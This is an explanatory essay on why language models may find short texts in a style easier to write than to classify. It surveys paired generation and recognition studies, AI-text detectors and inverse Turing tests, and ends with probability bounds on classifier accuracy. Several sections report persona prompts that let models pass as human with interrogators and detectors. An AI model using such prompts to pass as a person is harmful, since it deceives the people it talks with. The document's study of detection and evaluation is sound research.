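# Why language models may find short texts easier to generate than to classify

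## What it means to generate a style and to recognise one

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and people use such models both to write and to judge writing. For example, someone might ask a model to write a tweet in the style of Barack Obama, or show it a tweet and ask whether Obama or Donald Trump wrote it. Both tasks draw on knowledge of how Obama writes, but a model that does well on one may not do well on the other. In some experiments, models are better at producing text than at recognising it, and in others the reverse is true.

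Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, told three models to write tweets "exclusively in the style of" Trump and Obama. Each model produced 3,000 tweets per politician, averaging 15 to 19 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Generation means producing a text that is meant to have a stated property, such as a style, a tone or an author's manner. Recognition, also called discrimination or classification, means choosing the right label for a given text from a list. The target style is the style a generator should produce or, in a recognition task, the correct label. *Style or Content?* (2026) defines style as how a text is written, as opposed to what it is about. The two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a tweet defending the Affordable Care Act points to Obama as its author by its topic alone.

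A classifier is any system that assigns a label to a text, such as a network trained on thousands of labelled tweets, a single statistic with a cut-off, or a language model with the question in its prompt. A language model prompted to label or grade texts is called a judge. The question can take several forms. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), a study of how well models imitate ordinary people's writing, distinguishes authorship attribution, which picks an author from a set of candidates, from authorship verification, which decides whether two texts share an author. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) instead supplies a reference text and two candidates, and asks which candidate is closer to it in style.

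A paired test measures generation and recognition of the same property, ideally in the same model. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) cite an arithmetic example from September 2023, when ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. For style, they had a model rewrite a sentence to be more humorous, then showed the same model both versions and asked which was funnier. If the model picks the original, the rewrite may not have been funnier, or the model may have failed to recognise that it was, and the result doesn't show which.

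### Two probabilities

In *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) train models for both imitation and attribution. They define imitation as drawing a text from P(text | author), the probability of each possible text given the author. They define attribution as picking the author with the highest P(author | text), the probability of each author given the text.

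The probability of a text given a style is how often someone writing in that style would produce exactly that text. The probability of a style given a text is how likely it is that the text was written in that style rather than in one of the other candidate styles.

There are so many possible tweets that any particular one is extremely improbable under any style. This doesn't make generation harder, because a generator only has to produce some tweet that is reasonably typical of the target politician, even if another politician could have written it too. A recogniser has to determine whether another politician could have written the tweet, and the answer may be yes because styles overlap.

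The two tasks also differ in whether the model can choose the text. Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, surveys formal grammars, the rule systems that define which strings belong to a language. Producing a random valid string is trivial, but producing one under tight constraints can be as hard as parsing or harder, so the survey calls the common view that generation is easy and parsing hard misleading. One difference remains, which is that a recogniser must take the input it gets, while a generator may be able to choose what it produces. The survey contains no experiments, and results about grammars do not transfer to prose style, but this difference applies to both. A model writing as Trump can build the whole tweet around capital letters and an insult, while one labelling his real tweets also has to classify those that only thank a crowd in Ohio.

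When someone asks a language model who wrote a tweet, it continues the prompt with a name. It doesn't work out that name from the probabilities it would use to write a tweet, so the two need not agree, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Why the two scores are hard to compare

Researchers usually report recognition as the percentage of texts a model labels correctly. Random guessing among k equally common labels is right 1/k of the time, so the same percentage can be near chance or well above it, depending on k.

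Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, asked small open models to identify who wrote blog posts. In one experiment the models saw only anonymous author labels, with no sample of anyone's writing. Gemma, the best of the three models, scored 43.3% with three candidates, 28% with five, 12% with ten and 8% with fifteen. Guessing would give 33%, 20%, 10% and 7%, so Gemma was never far above chance, and the drop in its scores mostly reflects the growing number of candidates. In another experiment the models saw one writing sample per author, and another model, Qwen, also reached 43.3%, this time with ten candidates. Both 43.3% scores come from 13 right answers out of 30, but guessing would have got about 10 right with three candidates and only 3 with ten.

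Even 1/k is only a nominal floor, because the options themselves can contain clues to the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports a classifier that scored 39% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options each, from the options alone, without seeing the questions. In a style task, topic can provide similar clues. The choice of wrong options also affects the score. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports that GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the alternatives were far off the subject, but did so only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways.

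Studies usually score generation by pass rate, the share of outputs that a scorer accepts. *The Generative AI Paradox* used crowd workers as scorers; other studies use a judge or a trained classifier. The floor of a pass rate depends on how readily the scorer accepts outputs, so there is no fixed chance level like the 1/k of classification with k classes.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six models imitate Amazon reviewers. They measured the distance between each imitation and the reviewer's real texts, using a network that represents writing style as a list of numbers. An imitation passed if the distance was below 0.2648, the cut-off that best separated pairs of human reviews by the same author from pairs by different authors. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5% and GPT 5.2 never. Gemini's average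 distance was 0.30, not far above the cut-off, so a slightly looser one would probably have raised its pass rate considerably. Much of its lead also came from copying sentences rather than imitating style. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews repeated 743 sentences from the samples word for word, while the reviewers' own texts shared 58 with one another.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a tweet is in Obama's style. Its true-positive rate is the share of his real tweets that it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of other people's tweets that it wrongly accepts as his. A generator that writes competent political tweets but has no ability to imitate Obama should still pass at about the judge's false-positive rate, which is therefore the approximate floor for pass rates.

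Suppose 90% of a model's Obama tweets passed, and the same model labelled 70% of real tweets correctly. These two results alone do not show that the model writes the style better than it recognises it. The table gives four sets of conditions, with invented numbers, under which the results could arise. The last column gives the gain over the no-skill score as a share of the largest possible gain.

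| Reported score | Conditions | No-skill score | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of outputs passed | Lenient judge, accepts 85% of other politicians' tweets | 85% | 33% |
| 90% of outputs passed | Strict judge, accepts 5% of them | 5% | 89% |
| 70% of labels correct | Two candidates | 50% | 40% |
| 70% of labels correct | Ten candidates | 10% | 67% |

The same generation and recognition scores can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how strict the judge is and how many candidates the model chooses from. If the judge is lenient and there are ten candidates, the model is better at recognising a style than at writing in it. The opposite is true if the judge is strict and there are only two candidates.

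This correction fixes only the bottom of the scale, and the top can move too. If the judge accepts just 80% of Obama's real tweets, a pass rate of 90% means that it accepts imitations more often than real tweets, which isn't perfect imitation. And if many of the real tweets could have come from anyone, 70% may be close to the best any classifier could do. Some researchers build this ceiling into the score. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write like people of a given time and place between 1831 and 1930, and calibrates its scale for the hardest questions so that authentic period answers average 90 out of 100.

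### Naming a style and detecting AI text

An AI-text detector is a classifier that labels text "human-written" or "machine-written". The survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024) treats detection as a simplified form of authorship attribution. Detection is therefore an unusual case of recognition, and success at it does not predict success at naming a style.

In Alsadhan's experiment, classifiers built on BERT, a small language model that researchers often retrain for labelling, separated the politicians' real tweets from the imitations with 94.6% to 97.4% accuracy. The classifiers only had to tell human from machine, not Trump from Obama, so these figures leave open whether the Trump imitations sounded like Trump. One of the strongest cues was perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The imitations had median perplexities between 18 and 52, against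 65 for Trump's real tweets and 64 for Obama's, so perplexity helps a great deal in spotting a machine but hardly at all in telling the two men apart.

*Chronologic* reports both kinds of score for the same writing. Underwood and colleagues trained one classifier to estimate when a passage was written and another to tell authentic historical prose from machine-made text. On scales where 100 means a match with authentic passages, GPT-6-Astra scored 99.3 for date and 23.7 for authenticity. Its writing matched the requested period almost perfectly but was still recognisable as machine-made. Either score alone would mislead readers about how well the model imitates historical prose.

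Detection studies usually report false-positive and true-positive rates instead of a single accuracy figure, because wrongly accusing a human writer is a different mistake from missing a machine-written text. Moving the cut-off makes one mistake less common and the other more common. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, one detector at its default cut-off flagged 13.2% of 50-word human texts as machine-written. With a cut-off fitted to texts of that length, it flagged only 1.3% of the human texts and caught 67.3% of the machine-written ones.

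Either rate is misleading on its own. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write short German chat messages and then asked them, with five versions of the prompt, whether such messages came from a human or an AI. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. These true-positive rates are low, but a model that leans towards answering "human" would produce them even if it could tell the difference. Laubrock therefore separates sensitivity, the ability to tell the classes apart, from the criterion, the tendency to favour one answer. The models also rated their confidence. Going by its confidence ratings, Claude Opus 4.6 judged an AI message more likely to be AI than a human one in 69% to 90% of pairs, depending on the prompt, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

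Much of the evidence on text length comes from work on detecting machine-written text. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested three detectors on texts of 10 to 200 tokens, and none caught at least 80% of the machine-written texts at any length. Naming an author or a style presumably also gets harder as texts get shorter, but detection results can't show how quickly, because the cues are different.

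### The short-text hypothesis

A language model can often write a passable tweet in a requested style, but models and other classifiers struggle to label texts of that size. According to the short-text hypothesis, this gap is partly due to length, because a couple of dozen words are enough for a generator to include a recognisable marker and leave it little room for error, but may give a classifier almost no evidence. If so, the advantage of generation should shrink, and perhaps reverse, as texts get longer. Testing that prediction would mean testing one model on both tasks, with the same styles and at matched lengths.

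## Experiments that test both directions

Most tests that pair generation with classification don't test style. They have a model answer a question and then pick the answer from a list, or try to pass as a person in a chat and then try to spot the machine in other chats. Models do better at generation in some tests and at classification in others, and text length explains little of this variation.

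### Models against people

The best-known paired test comes from *The Generative AI Paradox*, named for its claim that models can produce text they don't understand. The paper compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and logical inference. Each model wrote responses to 500 items per dataset, and crowd workers marked them as acceptable or not. The same model also had to pick the right response from a list. For the human comparison, workers marked the datasets' human-written reference answers and did the picking task themselves.

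On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models did better than people at generating but worse than people at selecting. Both models did so on 7 datasets.

The hypothesis is that if a model and people score equally at generating, people score higher at selecting by more than some margin. The model need not score higher at generating than at selecting, and in the image half of the study it often didn't. On DrawBench, a set of difficult picture prompts, the image generator Midjourney produced a fitting picture for 63% of prompts, with four attempts at each. OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, chose the right picture out of two 85% of the time. The paper still counts this as support because people chose correctly every time and, it assumes, could not have drawn as well as Midjourney. So we can't use the 10-of-13 figure to determine whether a model writes better than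 it recognises.

The comparison also favored the humans, because each human selection was the majority vote of three workers from a screened pool. If each worker is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time, so voting could account for part of the human lead.

GPT-4's score fell from 100% to 19% on XSUM, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The easy wrong options were summaries of other articles. For the hard ones, the researchers replaced up to two names or similar details in the article with others from the same article, then had GPT-4 summarise the altered version. Random guessing would score 20% even with five options, so something led GPT-4 to favour the wrong summaries rather than guess. A bias towards its own wording may be part of the explanation, since GPT-4 had written the wrong summaries and people had written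 the right ones.

The researchers also noticed that models made most of their selection errors when the responses were long and difficult, as in summaries of long documents. This counts against the short-text hypothesis, but the researchers saw the pattern while looking through the errors and did not measure it. In XSUM, moreover, the long text is the article, not the summary. Finding a wrong name is also a different task from recognising a style, because a longer text makes a single false detail harder to find but provides more markers of a style.

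In a second experiment, the models wrote a passage and then answered multiple-choice questions about it. They often made mistakes, and people did better on the same questions. The evidence from a small set of hand-written questions is less convincing. For one of these, GPT-4 had written a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" before Bob draws the plan of their house. When asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 said he did so once. The researchers mark this as an error, but a careful reader might well give the same answer.

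Nobody appears to have repeated the 13-dataset comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test uses pictures. *GuessBench* (2025) asks models to identify what players have built in Minecraft. Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 40% of the builds. When the researchers gave the same model 100 of the answers and asked it to draw a matching build for each, 80% of its pictures were acceptable. However, Gemini could draw the most obvious version of each object, while the players' builds could be crude or odd.

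### Models that check their own rewrites

Li and colleagues instead measured how often a model, acting as a validator, agrees with what it wrote as a generator. If they had only asked whether each answer was correct, a model that always said yes would have scored as perfectly consistent. So in three of their six tasks, they asked the model for wrong answers as well as right ones and checked whether it could tell which kind it was shown. In the other three, they offered two options in random order. Guessing gives 50% in both designs.

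The tasks were doing ordinary arithmetic, changing one number in an equation to reach a new result, answering trivia questions, giving harmless replies to harmful questions, staying in a persona despite conflicting instructions, and rewriting a sentence in a given style. On average, GPT-3.5's answers were consistent with each other 79.1% of the time and GPT-4's 75.8%, excluding the harmful questions, to which both gave stock replies. Style was one of the easiest tasks, with 92.6% consistency for GPT-3.5, 94.3% for GPT-4, and 74.6% for Alpaca-30B, a weaker open model.

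High consistency on style doesn't show that the model is good at either generating or classifying it. A model could add a clumsy joke to a sentence and then pick the version with the joke as the funnier one. Choosing between an original and its rewrite is also easier than naming the style of a single text, because the model can see what changed.

Li and colleagues also scored the two sides separately for Alpaca-30B, which is more useful here. The last column of this table is corrected for guessing in the same way as before.

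| Task | Generator score | Validator accuracy | Validator's share of possible gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67% | 74% | 49% |
| Changing one number in an equation | 44% | 97% | 94% |
| Trivia | 66% | 65% | 31% |
| Harmless replies | 75% | 86% | 71% |
| Staying in persona | 42% | 82% | 63% |
| Style | 89% | 75% | 51% |

A blind guess almost never produces the right answer in arithmetic or trivia, so generation comes out ahead in both after adjusting for chance, even though the raw arithmetic scores favor validation. Generation has its clearest raw lead in style, 89% against 75%, on texts of about a sentence. But GPT-4 scored the rewrites, and it is unclear how lenient it was. If it would have accepted 80% of rewrites from a model with no sense of style, Alpaca would have achieved 46% of the possible gain over that baseline, and generation would no longer lead. For the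 smaller Alpaca-7B, even the raw scores show no lead for generation, with 61% at generating and 63% at validating.

The persona task also involves writing as someone else, but it shows the opposite pattern. In one example, the model is told to describe the benefits of the Second Amendment as a campaigner for gun control, and it writes a defense of the right to bear arms. When the model is then asked which of two personas probably wrote the text, it picks the supporter of the Second Amendment. This answer counts as inconsistent, although the model identified the persona correctly from the text and its mistake was in the writing.

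Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B on its own outputs where generator and validator agreed. After three rounds, its validator accuracy on style had risen from 75.4% to 85.3%, while its generator score had changed little, from 89.2% to 88.4%. They explain that when one of the two is much stronger, as with style, the examples on which both agree mostly reflect the stronger one, so only the weaker one improves. Consistency also rose from 66% to 87% on styles left out of training, including humour.

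The training improved recognition by ten points without using human labels or longer sentences. The sentences must have contained more evidence of style than the untrained model was using, so their shortness can't explain all of its errors.

### Witnesses and judges in the Turing test

In a Turing test, an interrogator chats with a witness and decides whether it is a person or a machine. Passing is a form of style imitation, with "human" as the target style. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label the witness in each of 500 transcripts from earlier live tests. Half the transcripts had human witnesses and half had machines. They call this an inverted Turing test, because a machine does the judging. In their displaced version, 109 students judged the witnesses by reading the transcripts and could not ask questions of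 their own.

GPT-4 correctly judged whether a witness was a person or an AI 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 31.4% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the live interrogators. The live interrogators could not tell the best GPT-4 witness from a person better than chance. GPT-4 labelled that witness human 70.9% of the time, but labelled real people human only 34.8% of the time. So GPT-4 could write well enough to pass as a person, but could not recognise people's writing.

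A score that far below 50%, though, means GPT-4 was responding to a real difference between people and machines but attaching the labels the wrong way round. Reversing all its verdicts would have made 63.6% of them correct, close to the live interrogators' accuracy. The comparison also favoured generation, because the best witness used the most successful of many hand-written prompts, while GPT-4 as judge had only one.

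GPT-4's accuracy rose from 36.4% to 58% when it judged 50 transcripts in series with its earlier verdicts left in view. It got no feedback, so the gain must have come from seeing a range of witnesses. The improvement is clear even with only 50 transcripts, but that is too few to show that 58% is better than guessing.

The length of the transcript had no significant effect on GPT-4's accuracy. Longer transcripts made the students less accurate, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Interrogators could end a chat early, and the researchers think they probably did so once the witness had given itself away, so the short transcripts may have held the best clues. The students' overall accuracy is uncertain because the paper gives it as 48.6% in one place and 58.2% in another.

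A simple statistical method classified 69% of the transcripts correctly, a higher share than any of the judges. It uses a language model far smaller than GPT-4 to measure how much less probable a message becomes after small changes to its wording. However, Rathi and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same transcripts, which inflates the result.

### Newer judges and newer witnesses

Models have since become much better judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) uses 557 pairs of chats from a later Turing test in which each interrogator spoke to one person and one machine for five minutes. The judge reads both chats and says which one was with the person, so random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored 48.3%, GPT-5.1 67.7%, GPT-5.5 75.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 77.9%. The original interrogators were right in 54.6% of these pairs.

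The machine witnesses were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Llama 405B and Eliza, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. All are older than the best judges, whose training data may include text from those models. The results therefore don't show how well Claude Opus 4.6 would judge a witness that was also Claude Opus 4.6.

The prompt given to the machine witness greatly affected the results. Without a persona, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified the human in 95.8% of pairs, and the live interrogators did so in 68.5%. When the machine was told to play a particular young man, Claude's score fell to 59.0% and the interrogators' to 39.9%, so the interrogators mistook the machine for the human about 60% of the time. Cameron Jones, who ran the original tests, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans".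 The persona results fit his claim, but they also depended on using the right prompt.

The persona prompt also specifies very short texts. It describes a nineteen-year-old who likes video games, never ends a sentence with a full stop and usually answers in fewer than five words. The short-text hypothesis predicts the drop in accuracy, but the prompt also changed the slang, the punctuation and the character's knowledge. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, did about as well on these witnesses as on the other language models, with 89.4% accuracy over the whole benchmark. Even the terse chats therefore contained enough evidence to identify most of the machines, but the language models judging them failed to use it.

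Hager and colleagues also split the chats by number of turns. Claude's accuracy ranged from 59% to 86% across the groups, with no steady trend. This is weak evidence about whether chat length affects accuracy, because some groups were small and the mix of witnesses may have differed between them.

Models are still poor at telling human speech from machine speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) played recorded dialogues to nine models and asked whether they were hearing a person or a machine. The models averaged 45.3% accuracy, against 72.8% for people, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 62.8%. Several models labeled nearly every dialogue as human.

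A current judge did far better on short stories. In *Can AI spot AI-written stories?*, Kucharski had GPT-5.5 write ten stories of under 400 words, telling it to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified all ten as AI and ten of Kucharski's own stories as human. This was a quick, informal test with one human author, and a judge that is right 75% of the time would still get ten out of ten about once in 18 tries. Still, recognition beat generation here on fairly short texts from current models. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the human stories to improve them, Claude strongly flagged only five of the ten.

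None of these newer tests puts one model in both roles. The closest is Laubrock's experiment, in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged German chat messages, including their own.

### Where recognition is ahead

*The Generative AI Paradox* includes an extra experiment that goes against the paradox in its title. GPT-4 had to write text under strict rules and then say whether the text obeyed them. It had little trouble with a word of at least 15 letters, but struggled with a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh "beach" and tenth "math". Under rules like these, it was often better at checking than at writing. Being short therefore doesn't make a text easier to generate than to classify when the requirements are this exact.

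The same thing can happen with facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compare asking a model for the capital of France with asking it whether Paris is the capital of France. They call the second task verification, which is recognition with the labels "correct" and "incorrect". They call the difference between the scores on the two tasks the generation-verification gap.

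They distinguish three types of gap. A factual gap separates recalling a fact from confirming it. A computational gap arises where finding a solution takes more work than checking one, as with many puzzles. An aesthetic gap separates recognising good work from producing it, as when readers can see that Shakespeare is good but can't write like him. Only the factual gap can be studied exactly, because a researcher can trace a fact to particular training sentences and mark each answer right or wrong.

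Davidson and colleagues tested current models on closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The generation score is the share of questions answered correctly. The verification score is

(1 − α) × (share of correct answers accepted) + α × (share of wrong answers rejected),

where α is the proportion of proposed answers that are wrong. They set α to 0.5. GPT-5.4 accepted 82% of correct answers and rejected 64% of wrong ones, which gives 73% for verification. Its generation score was 45%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83% and 65%.

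Guessing accounts for nearly all of those 28- and 18-point gaps. Suppose a model knows 45% of the facts and flips a coin to verify the rest. It will verify 45% + 27.5% = 72.5% correctly, almost exactly GPT-5.4's score. A model that knows 65% would get 82.5%, almost exactly Gemini's. Davidson and colleagues define a version of the verification score that subtracts the guessing rate, but they calculate these gaps without it. Refusals add to the difference, since both models declined to answer some of the open questions but never declined to verify.

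A real gap appears on facts that a model has half learned. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. At that accuracy, the coin-flipping model would verify 75% of scores correctly, but GPT-5.4 averaged 84%, accepting 80% of the correct scores and rejecting 88% of the wrong ones.

The controlled experiments are stronger evidence. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. In every model, verification improved before generation did, and for a time verification could be well above chance while generation was near zero. With enough training, the gap usually closed. When they then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed while verification declined more slowly.

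The models were worse at verification after the researchers changed the answer to a fact. They generated the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 had a milder form of this problem with pop charts. They were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the given position a week earlier or later.

Even when the answer is as short as a name or a basketball score, models generate and recognize it about equally well on average, and they recognize half-learned facts better than they generate them. This is probably because a fact has one right answer, whereas many different tweets would count as being in Obama's style.

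Alpaca-30B's style scores lean towards generation being ahead of recognition. One would expect the reverse, because style fits most naturally with the aesthetic gap. Davidson and colleagues mention earlier evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it, but preferring good writing is not the same as naming a style. They note that *The Generative AI Paradox* dealt with a different class of task from theirs, and they leave open why the gaps point in opposite directions.

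Research on models that judge their own answers is just as mixed. Many methods for improving a model's output rely on the model being better at checking than writing, and *The Generative AI Paradox* cites work in which models found invented or missing content in their own text. But Davidson and colleagues cite a test of Qwen-2 on ordinary factual questions that found no gap between the two skills, and another study in which the benefits of checking were fragile when the checker made mistakes.

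### The results side by side

No published experiment appears to measure both generation and classification in one model while varying text length. The comparison below therefore cannot separate the effect of length from differences in task, model and scoring. The shortest texts appear on both sides of the comparison.

| Task | Text length | Same model in both roles? | Which is ahead | Size of gap |
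|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 language tasks (*The Generative AI Paradox*) | Short answers to summaries | Yes | Generation, relative to people | 10 of 13 datasets for at least one model, 7 for both |
| Writing under strict rules (*The Generative AI Paradox*) | One word to two paragraphs | Yes | Often recognition | Depends on the rule |
| Rewriting in a style (Li and colleagues) | About a sentence | Yes, Alpaca-30B | Generation, if the scorer was strict enough | 89% against 75% |
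| Staying in persona (Li and colleagues) | Short response | Yes, Alpaca-30B | Recognition | 82% against 42% |
| Passing as human in chat (Rathi and colleagues) | Chat transcript | Yes, GPT-4 | Generation | Judge labelled 71% of the best witness's chats human, and 35% of real people's |
| Passing as human, no persona (Hager and colleagues) | Five-minute chat | No | Recognition | Claude Opus 4.6 right in 96% of pairs |
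| Passing as human, with persona (Hager and colleagues) | Five-minute chat, replies mostly under five words | No | Close to level | Claude Opus 4.6 right in 59% of pairs |
| Passing as a human author (Kucharski) | Under 400 words | No | Recognition | 20 of 20 stories labelled correctly |
| Minecraft builds (*GuessBench*) | Pictures | Yes, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Generation | 80% against 40% |
| Recalling and verifying facts (Davidson and colleagues) | A price, a score or a few numbers | Yes, GPT-5.4 | Recognition in raw scores | 73% against 45%, but about zero after correcting for guessing |

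## Why a good example of a style can be impossible to label

Part of the difference between these experiments' results comes from the texts rather than the models. A generator only has to produce one text that fits the style, while a classifier has to rule out every other style for whatever text it is given. Sometimes that is impossible because the text fits two styles equally well.

### From a text to a label

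Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability of a label. For two styles A and B and a text x,

P(A | x) = P(A) × P(x | A) / [P(A) × P(x | A) + P(B) × P(x | B)].

P(A) is the share of the texts in question that are in style A. P(x | A) is the probability that a text written in style A is x.

Suppose "Thank you, Ohio!" makes up one in 1,000 of Trump's tweets and one in 3,000 of Obama's. The tweet is then three times as probable under Trump's style as under Obama's, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. In a collection with equal numbers of tweets by each man, the probability that Trump wrote this one is 75%. If Obama wrote three quarters of the collection, the probability falls to 50%.

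In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) applies the same formula to AI-text detectors. A detector might catch 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flag 5% of human ones. If half the essays in a class are machine-written, a flagged essay has a 95% chance of being machine-written. If only 1% are, the chance is 16%, because false alarms far outnumber correct flags.

A model can write a tweet in Trump's style without accounting for how often Obama would have written the same tweet. Labeling the tweet as Trump's or Obama's depends on how likely each man was to write it, and the label is certain only if one of them could never have written it.

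### How overlap limits accuracy

Statisticians measure how far apart two styles are with the total variation distance (TV):

TV = ½ × Σ |P(x | A) − P(x | B)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if both styles produce every text equally often, and 1 if they have no text in common. The overlap is 1 − TV.

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) equivalently defines TV as the largest difference between the two styles' probabilities for any one set of texts. For example, if 60% of Trump's tweets and 10% of Obama's contained a word in capitals, TV would be at least 0.5.

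The limit on accuracy follows in a few lines, as in a proof in *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026). Any two-way classifier divides all possible texts into a set S, which it labels A, and the rest, which it labels B. If the two styles are equally common, its accuracy is

½ × P(S | A) + ½ × [1 − P(S | B)] = ½ + ½ × [P(S | A) − P(S | B)].

The last bracket is a difference between the probabilities of one set of texts, so it can't exceed TV. Therefore

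best accuracy = ½ + TV/2.

A classifier reaches this limit by always choosing the style under which the text is more probable. Schnell derives the same limit from the errors, because the best possible classifier is wrong whenever the less likely style produced the text.

That bracket is also the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If TV is 0.2, a judge that accepts 70% of the texts in style A must also accept at least 50% of those in style B.

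### Two people who send the same messages

Suppose Anna and Ben send one-line messages. Each sends stock messages like "On my way" and "Thanks!" 80% of the time, and Anna sends each stock message as often as Ben does. In the other 20%, Anna rhymes and Ben writes in capitals, and neither ever uses the other's style.

The shared messages add nothing to TV. Anna's rhymes and Ben's capitals each add 0.2 to the sum, so TV is half of 0.4, or 0.2, and the best possible accuracy is 60%. Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 messages from Anna, a classifier with perfect information about both people's writing labels the 20 rhymes correctly and has to guess on the other 80. It gets about 40 of those right, for a total of about 60.

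Suppose a model imitates Anna perfectly, sending each message as often as she does. Every message it sends is one that Anna sends, so the model is right every time. The best possible classifier still labels only 60% of the model's messages correctly, the same percentage as for Anna's own.

Another model sends only rhymes. The classifier labels all of them correctly, but anyone who knows Anna would soon notice that the model never sends an "on my way" message. The table compares these two models with Ben and with a model that sends only the shared messages. The rhymes-only and shared-only models send their messages in the same relative proportions as Anna does.

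| What the generator sends | Share that Anna might have sent | Share the best classifier labels "Anna" | TV from Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Anna sends, in her proportions | 100% | 60% | 0 |
| Only rhymes | 100% | 100% | 0.8 |
| Only shared messages | 100% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Everything Ben sends, in his proportions | 80% | 40% | 0.2 |

By TV, the model with the highest classifier score is the least like Anna, even less like her than Ben is. Other measures of likeness are reasonable too, and if wrong messages matter more than missing ones, Ben comes last because he sometimes writes in capitals. But no reasonable measure would put the rhyming model ahead of the perfect imitation, as the classifier scores do. A model that exaggerates a style's markers also gets a higher classifier score while becoming less like the original, though to a lesser degree.

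The 60% figure is for a classifier that guesses at random on the shared messages. If it instead labelled them all "Anna", it would be right about all of Anna's messages and only 20% of Ben's, which still averages 60%. An evaluator who tested it only on Anna's messages would see a perfect score.

Adding more candidates lowers the best possible accuracy further. If ten people had 80% of their messages in common, a classifier could at best get the distinctive 20% right and guess correctly on a tenth of the rest, for an accuracy of 28%. Guessing on every message would give 10%, so the classifier would gain 18 of the 90 percentage points available above guessing. With two people it would gain 10 of 50, which is also 20% of the available points, the same as the share of distinctive messages.

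### Why checking a proof is different

This seems to contradict the familiar rule that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei illustrates the rule with Sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates but checking a completed grid is trivial. Wei also lists exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

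The rule and these exceptions are about the amount of work. A completed grid or a long sum contains everything needed to check it, and a formal proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. The product of two large primes also determines which primes were multiplied, even though multiplying them is quick and recovering them can be infeasible in practice. But no amount of work will show whether Anna or Ben sent "On my way", because the message doesn't contain that information.

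Wei points out that people can often make checking easier by preparing for it, for instance by writing an answer key. For Anna's messages, the key would be the phone's record of who sent what, which is evidence from outside the text.

A classifier's accuracy also depends on the question it has to answer. A good enough classifier could correctly answer "Could Anna have sent this?" for every message in the example by accepting everything except Ben's capitals. This is ordinary checking, and the familiar rule may well apply. But "Did Anna or Ben send this?" can't be answered from the text for 80% of the messages, so the same classifier would do little better than guessing.

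Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a version of the familiar rule for language models. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, with no text in both groups. They then turn the model into a classifier, which accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. The test set is half valid texts, drawn as in training, and half random errors. They show that

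generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − (number of valid texts / number of errors) − δ,

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out at the threshold. They argue that δ is small after the first stage of training. The ratio is small too for facts like birthdays, where each correct date has 364 incorrect ones. If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time, the model must generate errors nearly 40% of the time.

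Guessing explains part of the factor of two. A model that knows nobody's birthday is wrong half the time when it classifies birthdays as correct or incorrect, but almost always wrong when it generates them. Still, the bound implies that generation is harder than classification for the same model.

The proof requires every text to be either valid or an error. "Thanks!" is valid for both Anna and Ben, so the bound can apply to judging whether Anna could have sent a message, but not to judging which of them sent it.

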